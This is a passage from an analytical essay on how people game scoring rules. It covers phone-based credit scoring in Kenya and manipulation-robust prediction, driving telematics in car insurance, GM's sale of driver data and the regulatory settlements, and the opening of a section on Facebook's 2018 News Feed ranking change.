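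$$b\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(x - x_0)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x - x_0 = \frac{b}{c}.$$

Here $c$ measures how hard the behavior is to change. With a reward of 2 per call and $c$ = 0.5, she makes 2 / 0.5 = 4 extra calls. If the lender rewards texts instead, and $c$ is only 0.1 for texts, she sends 20 extra texts for the same reward. Those texts earn her 2 × 20 = 40 and take ½ × 0.1 × 20² = 20 in effort. In this model, effort always offsets half of the reward people earn by adapting.

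If everyone found texting equally easy, the lender's predictions wouldn't suffer, because it could subtract 20 from each customer's count. Customers would still have sent those extra texts for nothing. The predictions can get worse when some customers find texting easier than others. Suppose that frequent texters repay more reliably, and that Wanjiru naturally sends 30 texts a week and Achieng 20. If both have a cost of 0.1, they end up at 50 and 40, and the lender still ranks them correctly. But if Achieng has a cheap texting plan and a cost of 0.05, she adds 40 texts and reaches 60, so the lender wrongly ranks her above Wanjiru.

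A standard statistical method fits its weights to how people behaved when nothing depended on their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose weights that should predict well after people have changed their behavior in response to them. Their method needs an estimate of $c$ for each behavior and of how much $c$ varies between people. It usually puts less weight on behaviors that some people can change much more easily than others. Computer scientists had already studied the problem in theory. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and co-authors showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general. The problem is manageable when the rule is a weighted sum of behaviors and the costs are quadratic, like the one above.

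The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it often. An employee of a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the bank updates its models of existing customers every month. Björkegren and colleagues show, in a simulation with deliberately severe manipulation, that retraining can go wrong even when everyone knows the rule perfectly. Their standard rule has a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond. Retraining shifts weight away from the easily faked behavior. People then stop faking it, so it becomes informative again, and the next retraining restores its weight. The rule was still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. The manipulation-robust rule has a much higher error on the original data, about 7, but that error stays about the same in use.

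### The experiment in Nairobi

To find out how easily people can change their behavior, the researchers built an app called Smart Sensing. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, to install it on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts, location and battery level, but not the content of messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead. The average weekly reward was about the size of a typical digital loan at the time ($4.80).

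Each participant received a randomly chosen challenge every week. In control weeks, the payment was the same however people used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few challenges deducted money instead. Because the challenges were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behavior to the incentives.

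People changed their behavior when they were paid to. An extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called in those hours by only 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but the evidence that rewards worked across all the behaviors is strong. Some rewards also affected other behaviors. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call.

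The researchers used these responses to estimate $c$. The last column below applies the b/c formula to a reward of one cent.

| Behavior | Estimated cost $c$ | Extra per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Making a call that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Hearing by text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

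Texts were easier to change than calls, and behaviors participants controlled themselves were generally easier to change than those that depended on others. Complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behavior. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, mostly for reasons the survey did not capture. So a lender can't correct for gaming just by asking applicants how good they are with phones.

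### Keeping the rule secret or publishing it

From November 2019 to January 2020, the researchers tested complete scoring rules. The app might offer up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner." Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The app scored some participants with a standard rule and others with a manipulation-robust one, and each rule used at most three behaviors. Some participants learned only the prize and the trait the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn.

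The standard income rule paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and paid 0.07 cents per text received. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced the payment for texts received with a small deduction for evening texts. The b/c formula predicts that a typical person who knew the standard rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 / 0.035). The robust rule's deduction for texts sent would reduce the number by about 3.

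When the rule was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behavior across all the rules went against what the rule rewarded. When participants could see the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, although only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. Borrowers who don't know the rule may still change their habits, but they have to guess how, and their guesses may differ. Unlike the published FICO categories, a secret phone score probably can't give borrowers a common standard of conduct, unless a rumor about it happens to be right.

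The next table shows the typical error in the payments, compared with what each person should have received given her actual income, intelligence and so on. (It is a root mean squared error, so large mistakes count for more.)

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one would raise the error by only 9.3%. Disclosed robust rules had 11% lower error than disclosed standard ones, a statistically significant difference. The two kinds performed about equally well when kept secret. This is relevant to legal rights to an explanation because it suggests that a lender that publishes its formula could lose less accuracy by using a robust rule than a standard one.

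These figures replace the more widely available ones in the July 2023 draft of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, which put the losses at 17% for standard rules and 6% for robust ones. The 23% and 9.3% are current, because the August 2026 online appendix to their *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) has the same four error values as the 2025 manuscript. The 9.3% is the loss from switching from secret to disclosed rules, which the draft put at under 8%. It isn't a direct update of the draft's 6%, which was the robust rule's own loss from disclosure and is about 11% with the new error values (4.13 / 3.71).

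The advantage of robust rules when disclosed seems more certain than the exact amount by which disclosure increases error. When Björkegren and colleagues looked only at people whom they had never paid for any of the behaviors in a rule, both kinds of rule had a lower error when disclosed than when secret, though the errors for secret rules were very noisy. For the standard rules, the error was $4.68 when disclosed and $5.12 when secret. The robust rules still did better. The researchers also chose characteristics for which the two methods gave noticeably different rules, and they acknowledge that this tends to favor cases sensitive to manipulation. People also gamed the standard rules less than the model predicted, and the error after disclosure was $4.64 rather than the predicted $7.78.

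Phone use was also a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the differences between participants. A lender with years of transaction records may predict much better, and its customers have more at stake than a few dollars a week. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary phone users will game a rule they understand, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy a real lender would lose.

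### Gaming and real improvement

Everything people did to win these rewards was gaming, because the researchers had recorded each person's income in advance, and making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. A loan is different because the lender wants to know whether the borrower will repay, and some of what she does to qualify could affect whether she repays.

One example is saving in a mobile-money account to get a larger loan. If the borrower really saves, she may be better able to repay. She could also borrow from a cousin on the day the lender checks her balance and return the money the next morning. Suppose each unit of balance is worth 2 to her, and the cost is 0.5 for real saving and 0.1 for the cousin's money. By the b/c formula, she saves 4 and borrows 20, so her balance rises by 24, of which only a sixth is improvement.

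Doubling the reward would double both amounts and leave the proportion the same. The lender should instead measure her average balance over the month, which a one-night loan barely raises. If that raised the cost of using the cousin's money to 2, she would borrow only 1, and four-fifths of the increase would be real. Newer American credit scores use trended data in a similar way.

In 2019, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, and separately Smitha Milli and co-authors, studied rules that use only behaviors with a causal effect on the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that gets students to study and learn. In lending, such a rule may predict repayment less accurately, because the lender has to give up behaviors that predict repayment without causing it. The lender also has to know which behaviors cause repayment, and ordinary lending records show only which ones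 are correlated with it. In the 2020 paper *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, John Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that designing such rules requires working out cause and effect.

A manipulation-robust rule doesn't solve this problem, because a behavior can be hard to fake without being worth encouraging. Participants barely changed the average length of their calls, so a robust rule could safely rely on call length if it predicted repayment, even though longer calls don't help anyone repay a loan. Savings may be worth encouraging even if they are easy to fake, as with the cousin's money.

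The robust method protects the lender's accuracy but doesn't account for whether the behavior it encourages is good for borrowers, or how much effort they waste. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a policymaker could add a term for this effort, but that a profit-maximizing firm might be content to have everyone spend effort on gaming.

In some cases, the method would encourage more gaming. If reliable borrowers find a behavior easier to fake than others do, then faking it is a sign of reliability, and the robust rule gives that behavior more weight. The lender's predictions improve as its customers spend more effort on something useless. In the Kenyan income rule, the method instead gave people less reason to change their texting. That was probably good for them, but it was a by-product of improving the predictions.

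Changes that make borrowers more likely to repay may still not help them. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that some Kenyans pay off one digital loan by taking out another. The first lender records a successful repayment and may raise the borrower's limit, although the borrower's total debt hasn't shrunk. A rule that rewarded only behaviors that cause repayment could still reward borrowing from one lender to repay another.

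### Making borrowers fit the models

Mwesigwa spent February to November 2025 in Nairobi, following four startups that build credit-scoring systems and interviewing 30 people, mostly from startups, banks, phone companies and policy organizations. The study is good evidence of how lenders think but weaker evidence of what borrowers do, since most of its information about borrowers comes secondhand from people who build, sell or regulate the scores.

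The lenders worry a good deal about gaming. A data scientist at one large bank explained that customers could move money around just to raise their limits if they realized that frequent account use counted in their favor. The bank now bases 85% of the final score on the credit bureau's data and only 15% on its own, which restricts how much customers can raise their limits this way. This is a cruder version of the robust method, because it puts a fixed cap on the weight of the bank's data instead of estimating how easily people can change each behavior.

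The cap disadvantages people who don't borrow formally. One interviewee, who had built risk models abroad, said that not having formal credit is culturally a good thing in Kenya. A bank that relies mainly on bureau records may find little evidence in such a person's favor, much as the FICO score provides little information about Americans who avoid debt.

Moonshot looks for suspicious patterns, such as one phone used for 20 loan applications in 10 days under four different numbers. The Bloomberg swindler would have produced a pattern like this, but so might relatives or neighbors who share a phone, which is common in rural Kenya and among poorer people in cities. The lenders say they want to bring these people into the credit system. Someone who lends her phone to her sister may now look like a fraud risk, and if she finds out, she has a reason to stop sharing it.

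Kenyan phone companies resell long-inactive numbers, so a new owner can inherit the previous owner's debts and place on a credit bureau's blacklist. By 2020, the bureaus had listed more than 2.6 million Kenyans for unpaid debts, and about 15% of them owed less than $2.

Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that lenders make their models "safe for worlds" while reshaping those worlds to be "safe for models." The second phrase means that borrowers come under pressure to live in ways the models can handle, with one phone, one number and a tidy record. The interviews support the claim that lenders treat other arrangements as risky, but they don't show how many people have stopped sharing phones or betting on sports as a result. The researchers do mention borrowers changing SIM cards and borrowing from one lender to pay another, which look more like ways to get around the lenders' requirements than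 to meet them.

The government launched its own digital loan scheme, the Hustler Fund, in November 2022 to reach people whom other lenders had turned down or offered very little. An engineer at a phone company told the researchers that the fund's designers chose not to use two standard signals, sports betting and the amount of money passing through an account. Kenya's president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. A 2025 report by the Kenya Human Rights Commission put the fund's default rate at 68.3%.

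The fund removed lenders' signals and blacklists at the same time, lent to people whom others considered risky, and looked to some of the businesses involved more like a political promise than a loan program. Any of these could have affected its default rate, so although lenders could cite the rate as proof that they need their signals and blacklists, it doesn't establish that. Unlike the private lenders, the fund had a public mandate, and it used its discretion to stop counting a common pastime against applicants.

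## Car insurance that monitors driving

Car insurers have traditionally estimated accident risk from facts about a customer, such as age, address and past claims. Telematics, which uses a device, a phone or the car itself to record how someone drives, lets them take driving into account too. Progressive, a large American insurer, introduced its telematics program, Snapshot, in 2008. By January 2026, every major American car insurer had a telematics program and one in four drivers opted in, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

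Monitored car insurance ought to be one of the better ways to steer people with a commercial objective. Slowing down prevents crashes, whereas moving a balance between two credit cards doesn't prevent a default. Insurers usually tell customers which habits they reward, and most customers want to avoid an accident anyway.

### From a hard brake to a premium

Most programs record some combination of mileage, time of day, speed, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. Some use a device that customers plug into their cars. Others use an app that reads the phone's location and motion sensors and has to infer whether the phone's owner was driving or was a passenger.

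An app can count "hard braking" only after someone has chosen a threshold for it. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) used an app with the same algorithms as many insurers' programs. The table shows what the app counted, roughly how well someone had to drive to score 90 out of 100, and the averages for 1,449 American drivers over six weeks without feedback.

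| Behavior | What counts | Roughly a score of 90 | Average driver | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld phone use | Time spent handling the phone | Under 3 minutes per hour | 3.8 minutes | 92.5 |
| Speeding | 10 mph or more over the limit | Under 15 seconds per hour | 2.4 minutes | 71.2 |
| Hard braking | Slowing at 0.30 g or more | Under 3 per 100 miles | 8.6 | 75.6 |
| Rapid acceleration | Speeding up at 0.27 g or more | Under 1 per 100 miles | 10.3 | 67.3 |

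(g is the acceleration of a falling object. A driver who brakes at 0.30 g loses about 6.6 mph every second and would stop from 30 mph in under five seconds.) The overall score was the unweighted average of the four, 76.7 for these drivers.

The insurer then has to turn a score into a price. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, summarize how American insurers calculate a premium:

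$$\text{premium} = \text{base rate} \times \text{driver} \times \text{vehicle} \times \text{location} \times \text{tier} \times \text{coverage} + \text{loading}$$

Each factor is a number near 1 that raises or lowers the price. The tier factor reflects past claims, traffic violations and credit history, and the loading covers overheads and profit.

Suppose the base rate for six months is $200. A young driver's age multiplies it by 1.25, her crowded neighborhood by 1.2 and her tier by 1.1. Her other factors are 1, and a loading of $50 is added. Her premium is 200 × 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 + 50 = $380, which is also the average six-month price of liability coverage in Jin and Vasserman's data.

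The insurer they studied took an average of 4.6% off the first premium of anyone who agreed to monitoring, so she would pay $362.52 for the first six months. Drivers with an average score then got about 7% off every later premium, which would bring hers to $353.40. Over three years she would save about $150, if nothing else changed. The insurer could instead raise the premium for a bad enough score, but rarely did. A 10% surcharge would bring hers to $418.

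Customers knew that high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking counted against them, but not how much each one counted. They knew more than the borrowers in Nairobi did when the scoring rule was secret, but less than those borrowers did when they could see the formula. This was probably enough to guide their driving, since the device could also beep when it recorded something that would count against them.

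### Careful drivers and more careful driving

Monitored drivers file fewer claims than other drivers. That could be because monitoring makes people drive better, or because careful drivers are more willing to let an insurer monitor them. An insurer profits either way, but monitoring makes the roads safer only if it improves people's driving.

Jin and Vasserman separated the two using records of more than a million customers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer monitored only new customers who agreed to it, and only for up to six months. The researchers could therefore compare the same people's claims during and after monitoring, and use drivers who were never monitored to allow for any general trend. These are the liability claims per 1,000 drivers in each six-month period, before any statistical adjustment:

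| | First six months | Average of the next two periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first six months | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Not monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |

When monitoring stopped, claims rose by 7 among previously monitored drivers and fell by 1 among the others, so ending monitoring appears to have added about 8. After adjusting for differences between customers, the researchers estimated the increase at 9, which means that monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car. The device recorded for only 142 days on average. Scaling the effect to a full six months gives 29.5%, the source of the often-repeated finding that drivers become 30% safer while monitored.

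During the first six months, monitored drivers had 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers, after adjustment. Changed driving explains 9 of these, or 64%. The other 5 reflect selection, because people who would have had fewer accidents anyway were more likely to sign up. Selection continued after enrollment. About 27% of participants dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect.

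The score predicted drivers' later claims well. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims than people who had declined the program, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) studied more than 100,000 people who asked a major American insurer for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. For those who chose monitoring, the researchers had daily driving records for up to six months. By the end, daily hard brakes had fallen by an average of 21%, but mileage had not changed significantly. Younger drivers improved more than older drivers, and women more than men. The insurer never used the data to raise anyone's price, and the average participant earned a permanent discount of 12%.

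Drivers also improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where premiums are typically higher and a percentage discount is worth more. This suggests that money mattered as well as feedback. The sensors collected no data on customers before they enrolled or on those who declined, so the 21% measures improvement only among people who knew from the first day that the insurer was monitoring them. It excludes any improvement a driver made as soon as she plugged in the device, such as braking more gently.

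Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers signed up, whereas in the data of Soleymanian and colleagues, the insurer had classified those who enrolled as riskier than average. Both findings can be true, because a customer who knows she drives carefully, but whose age and record make her look dangerous, has the most to gain from being monitored.

Ebert and colleagues avoided self-selection by assigning drivers to groups at random. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads, recorded their driving with an app for six weeks, and then divided them into four groups for twelve weeks. A control group received no feedback. The other three groups got weekly text messages about their driving and could earn up to $100 at the end, depending on their overall score. One of these received feedback on all four behaviors, as in a typical insurance program. The other two worked on one behavior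 at a time, with a goal that either the researchers or the drivers set. The app kept recording for six weeks after the feedback ended.

All three kinds of feedback worked about equally well. Compared with the control group, drivers who received feedback sped 11% to 13% less, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. The table compares the standard program with the control group.

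| | Control, 12 weeks | Feedback, 12 weeks | Control, next 6 weeks | Feedback, next 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The control group also knew that the app was recording them, so the differences come from the feedback and the money, not from being observed. Jin and Vasserman couldn't separate these effects, so their 30% includes both.

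Phone use, perhaps the most dangerous of the four habits, didn't improve at all. Ebert blames the scoring. The average participant handled her phone for about 6% of her driving time, but a default setting in the app gave her what amounted to an "A" for it, so she probably worked on other habits instead. He thinks the average grade should have been a "C." Drivers in effect learned from the default setting that their phone use was acceptable, although nobody had decided that it was.

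*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a randomized trial among an insurer's customers. Feedback combined with a delayed reward cut handheld phone use while driving by 15%, but neither made a difference alone.

### What lasted

Jin and Vasserman estimate that most of the improvement disappeared once the device was removed. Drivers who had been monitored still had somewhat fewer claims than others, but the researchers attribute this to careful people being more likely to enroll. They used records of earlier speeding violations to look for signs that drivers had learned to be safer, and found none. Some learning is still possible. The researchers couldn't see how customers' claims had changed before they joined the insurer, so a small lasting improvement would be hard to distinguish from the effect of who enrolled.

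In the trial by Ebert and colleagues, the overall improvement persisted six weeks after the feedback and rewards ended. Some separate effects, including those on hard braking and acceleration in the standard program, were no longer statistically significant, although the averages had barely changed. Ebert and colleagues take the overall result as reassurance that discounts don't just go to risky drivers who behave well for a few months.

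I would be more cautious about that conclusion, because the app was still on participants' phones. They knew this and received $5 a week for keeping it working. The trial shows that better driving can continue for at least six weeks after the reward for it ends, while Jin and Vasserman's results concern what happens after the recording stops. Their study also counted claims rather than the driving habits measured in the trial. *FEEDBACK trial* is the protocol for a further experiment, designed to measure police-reported crashes during and after a program of feedback and rewards.

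If people drive well because they are being monitored, an insurer that wants fewer crashes has a reason to keep monitoring them. A short trial period is enough to identify the careful drivers, but the insurer might need to monitor everyone else permanently to keep them careful.

### The insurer as a safety regulator

In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, the law professor Ben-Shahar argues that governments should welcome monitoring. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Speed cameras work, but mostly near the cameras, and only drivers who are caught get fined. An insurer that monitors driving can check every trip and adjust the price to match, as often as monthly for Tesla's insurance. Ben-Shahar calls this "a type of private regulation of care levels" and compares its potential with that of the most important safety technologies in history.

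This has several advantages. Police enforcement is expensive, and Ebert and colleagues note concerns about racial disparities in traffic stops, while an app applies the same threshold to everyone. In their trial, drivers improved by similar amounts regardless of age, sex, race and ethnicity. Legislatures had also already decided that people shouldn't speed, so the standard is familiar to the public.

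Ben-Shahar probably overstates the benefit. He estimates roughly 30% fewer fatal accidents, relying partly on Jin and Vasserman, who counted liability claims rather than deaths. His other main source is a study by Reimers and Shiller, in which fatal accidents fell by 4.61% after 9% of drivers had enrolled. If those drivers accounted for the whole decline, and had been as likely as anyone else to be in a fatal accident, their rate must have fallen by 51% (4.61 / 9), which Ben-Shahar himself finds "almost too good to be true."

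He adds that early participants were probably safer than average, in which case enrolling everybody would have an even greater benefit. Jin and Vasserman, however, suspect that people who decline monitoring are less able to change how they drive, so the effect on the whole population would be smaller than 30%. Reckless drivers have more bad habits to give up, but they may refuse the device because they know they won't change. Experiments that assign monitoring at random could settle this only if they included people who would normally refuse it, and those people don't volunteer for driving studies.

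Jin and Vasserman also estimate that the program produced a total gain of $13.30 a year per customer, averaged over everyone in the market, including the large majority who weren't monitored. Almost two-thirds of this came from safer driving. The total gain is a real benefit, but it equals only 1.7% of the premium.

Ben-Shahar also argues that monitoring could make pricing fairer. Getting married can lower a man's premium immediately, even though his driving hasn't changed. If insurers could observe how he drives, they would have less need for his marital status, education or credit history. This would be fairer than basing a widow's premium on her late card payments. In the program Jin and Vasserman studied, however, the insurer applied its monitoring discount on top of the usual factors. The driver in the earlier example still has a tier factor of 1.1 applied to her premium after earning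 her 7% discount. Telematics makes it possible to drop the old factors, but an insurer has no reason to drop one that still helps it predict claims.

Whether insurers govern drivers, in the sense defined at the beginning, depends largely on how easily drivers can refuse. Liability insurance was compulsory in all 22 states in the study, and Americans often can't manage without a car. But customers could decline the device and still buy the same policy at the ordinary price, and most did. Switching insurers was harder for those who had accepted, because competitors couldn't see their scores and so had no basis for matching the discount. State regulators supervise how insurers set prices, which gives the arrangement more public authority than a lender's private scoring rule. But regulators mostly check whether a price reflects risk, and a factor can predict claims even if it isn't conduct the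 public wants to discourage.

### Charging for what drivers can't change

The program that Jin and Vasserman studied counted night driving against customers. This penalty would give a nurse whose shift ends at 2 a.m. very little reason to change when she drives, because she would have to change jobs to avoid it.

The $b/c$ formula from the Kenyan experiment applies here too, with $c$ again measuring how hard the behavior is to change. Suppose each night trip costs a driver 2 units in lost discounts, so $b$ is 2. For someone who goes out at night for fun, $c$ might be 0.5, and she would make 2 / 0.5 = 4 fewer trips a month. If $c$ is 20 for the nurse, she would make only 2 / 20 = 0.1 fewer, so she pays for almost every trip she was already making and the roads are hardly any safer.

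An insurer could reply that night driving is more dangerous whatever the reason, and that if the nurse doesn't pay for the extra risk, other customers must. That is a reasonable argument about how to share the cost of accidents, but it differs from Ben-Shahar's argument about safety, because charging the nurse more saves no lives. The safety argument supports basing prices only on behavior that people can change, while an insurer that wants accurate predictions will use any behavior that correlates with claims.

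Economists had predicted that charging for insurance by the mile would reduce driving by 8% to 10%, according to Ben-Shahar, but Soleymanian and colleagues found no change in how far monitored customers drove. A 12% discount isn't enough for most people to move closer to work. The program in the study rewarded several things at once, so a purely per-mile price might have had more effect. Drivers who cover long distances impose more risk on others, so there is an argument for charging them more even if they don't drive less.

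Hard braking is easier to change, but it is only a proxy for bad driving. It predicts crashes largely because people who brake hard have often been speeding or following too closely. Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident. But sometimes a driver brakes hard because a child has run into the road, and a good insurer should want her to.

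Ebert and colleagues recognized that drivers trying to avoid hard braking might hesitate in an emergency. One of the safety tips they sent to trial participants told them to slam on the brakes if they needed to prevent a crash, and suggested driving defensively to avoid most such situations. An insurer can give the same advice, but a sensor that measures only deceleration will still count an emergency stop as hard braking.

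Counting hard brakes per mile also affects who scores well. Suppose two equally careful people each brake hard once a day because of someone else's mistake. One drives 10 miles a day through a city and the other drives 50 miles a day on highways. The city driver has 10 hard brakes per 100 miles and the highway driver has 2, so only the highway driver meets the standard for a score of 90. City traffic may well be riskier per mile, in which case a higher price might be accurate, but the score would be a poor guide to which of them needs to drive better.

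The threshold is partly a matter of convention. The app used by Ebert and colleagues counted anything from 0.30 g upward, but they note that other researchers have used 0.40 g, and the FEEDBACK protocol specifies 0.5 g. Slowing at 0.35 g would therefore count against a driver under the first definition but not the other two.

The rule as a whole seems to have encouraged better driving. Monitored drivers' claims fell by 23%, which wouldn't have happened if they had only learned to avoid the sensor's thresholds. The rule can still treat particular people badly, and a lower average number of claims wouldn't reveal that.

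### General Motors and the drivers who didn't know

People in the programs described so far knew that an insurer was monitoring their driving. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a feature connected to its OnStar navigation and emergency service. GM presented it as a way to assess and improve their driving. According to the regulators who later took action, GM also sold their driving data to brokers, who supplied it to insurers.

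The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, announced its complaint in January 2025, alleging that GM had used a misleading enrollment process and that some customers didn't know they had signed up. The company collected the locations of some cars every three seconds and recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. Consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for businesses to consult, put the information into reports that insurers used to set prices and deny coverage. One customer complained to GM that "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

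*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that dealership employees earned bonuses for signing customers up for the program and that GM ranked dealerships by enrollment. The states also said that GM had mistakenly told more than 370,000 customers that they weren't enrolled. GM later removed them from the program without telling them about the mistake, and allegedly let the brokers and insurers keep the data it had already sold them.

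In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers, and GM ended its program. A prosecutor quoted by the Times of San Diego (2026) said the California case began when one person requested a report on the data held about them and found location records in it.

Three sets of regulators have since reached settlements with the company:

| Regulator | Date | Main terms |
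|---|---|---|
| FTC | Final order in January 2026 | Five-year ban on giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies; duties on consent, access and deletion for 20 years |
| California | May 2026 | $12.75 million penalty; five-year ban on selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies; limits on how long GM keeps data |
| 35 other states and the District of Columbia | October 2026 | $220 million; express consent before collecting or sharing data; limits on collection; better training and oversight of dealers |

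GM says the states' agreement reinforces steps it had already taken to protect privacy. A separate lawsuit by Texas was still open when Smalley reported on the settlement at the end of October. The California deal needed court approval.

The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) says that GM reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to the two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. The $220 million settlement alone is 11 times that. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were involved, so GM is paying the states about $21 per driver. In the earlier example, a 10% surcharge would cost a driver $38 over one six-month policy period, which is more than GM is paying the states on her account.

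A score that drivers don't know about can raise their premiums, but they can't learn from it. When an insurer tells its customers that it will penalize hard braking, they can leave more space between cars. A Smart Driver participant might have braked more gently because the feature gave her feedback, but she couldn't respond to a price she didn't know about. Ben-Shahar's argument depends almost entirely on drivers responding. If they don't, the insurer gets a better prediction, but the public gets little or no additional safety.

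By the definitions used here, secretly using the data isn't normative power either, since people can't follow a standard they have never heard of. It gave insurers power over what drivers paid but almost none over how they drove. An open program gives the insurer more power over how people drive, but the program's benefit also comes from that power.

Secrecy may even have helped insurers that cared only about prediction. The customers Jin and Vasserman studied drove better than usual while the device was in place, so their scores didn't quite show how they would drive later. People who don't know that an insurer is monitoring them have no reason to drive better than usual. An insurer that buys their data also learns about people who would have refused monitoring. GM's customers had no chance to ask for compensation. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need to expect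 a gain of $93 before agreeing to monitoring, whether because of the intrusion, the bother or the effort of driving more carefully.

### What consent leaves unchanged

The GM settlements mostly regulate how GM handles data. The FTC order requires express consent before GM collects, uses or shares data from its cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency responders. Customers must be able to see their data, have it deleted and turn off precise location tracking where the car allows it. These rights would have prevented much of what went wrong. They also return drivers to a situation where they know the score exists and can adapt to it.

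But drivers who can choose whether to be scored still have no say over which behavior the scoring rewards. Once the five-year ban expires, the order would allow GM to pass a customer's data to a consumer reporting agency again if it properly obtains her consent. An insurer in most states could then count the same stop as a hard brake, add the same charge for a night shift and keep the same formula secret. The insurers and brokers that turned the data into prices aren't parties to the GM settlements.

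The choice to refuse monitoring is worth less if drivers have to pay more for refusing. Safe drivers gain most from monitoring, and as they leave the unmonitored group, its average risk rises. If insurers then raise prices for those who remain, the next-safest drivers have a reason to join too, and this can continue until refusing suggests bad driving. Economists call this unraveling. Jin and Vasserman found that it hadn't happened. The insurer didn't raise prices for customers who declined, and a large surcharge wouldn't have been profitable, because people disliked monitoring and could go to a competitor.

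The paper's data end in 2016, when the insurer had little competition in monitoring. The paper cites an estimate that monitoring covered under 4% of the market in 2014. Now one in four drivers opts in and every major insurer offers a program, so an unmonitored customer may have fewer good alternatives. I don't think this shows that unraveling has begun, but the evidence against it comes from a very different market.

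Some states regulate the scoring rule directly. California lets insurers use devices to verify mileage, but not to set prices based on how, when or where people drive. That law probably protected Californian drivers more than any privacy promise did. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of them without their knowledge. The state's investigation found that their premiums hadn't risen as a result, likely because insurers weren't allowed to use the data. Ben-Shahar's main complaint about the law is that it denies Californians the discounts and feedback that seem to make drivers safer elsewhere.

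New York allows insurers to use monitoring data to lower premiums but not to raise them. This protects the nurse from a surcharge, although she may still miss a discount that people with daytime jobs receive. The state also restricts how insurers use distracted-driving data in the final score. If insurers can reward drivers for braking gently but not for putting down the phone, drivers have less reason to stop using their phones at the wheel, which Ebert and colleagues consider especially dangerous.

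A regulator could instead decide which behaviors may affect the price. It might let insurers charge more for speeding and phone use, which drivers can control, require them to publish their thresholds for hard braking, and bar them from considering the hour at which someone drives to work. Other customers would then pay for some of the extra risk of night driving. The regulator would have to defend that choice openly, whereas an insurer can settle the same question by choosing a coefficient.

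## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and what publishers and parties did

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the personalized list of posts people see when they open the site. The new objective was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of likes, comments and other responses to posts. Many publishers and political parties had come to depend on the News Feed for an audience. Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

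Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He said research had found that passively consuming videos and articles was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation."

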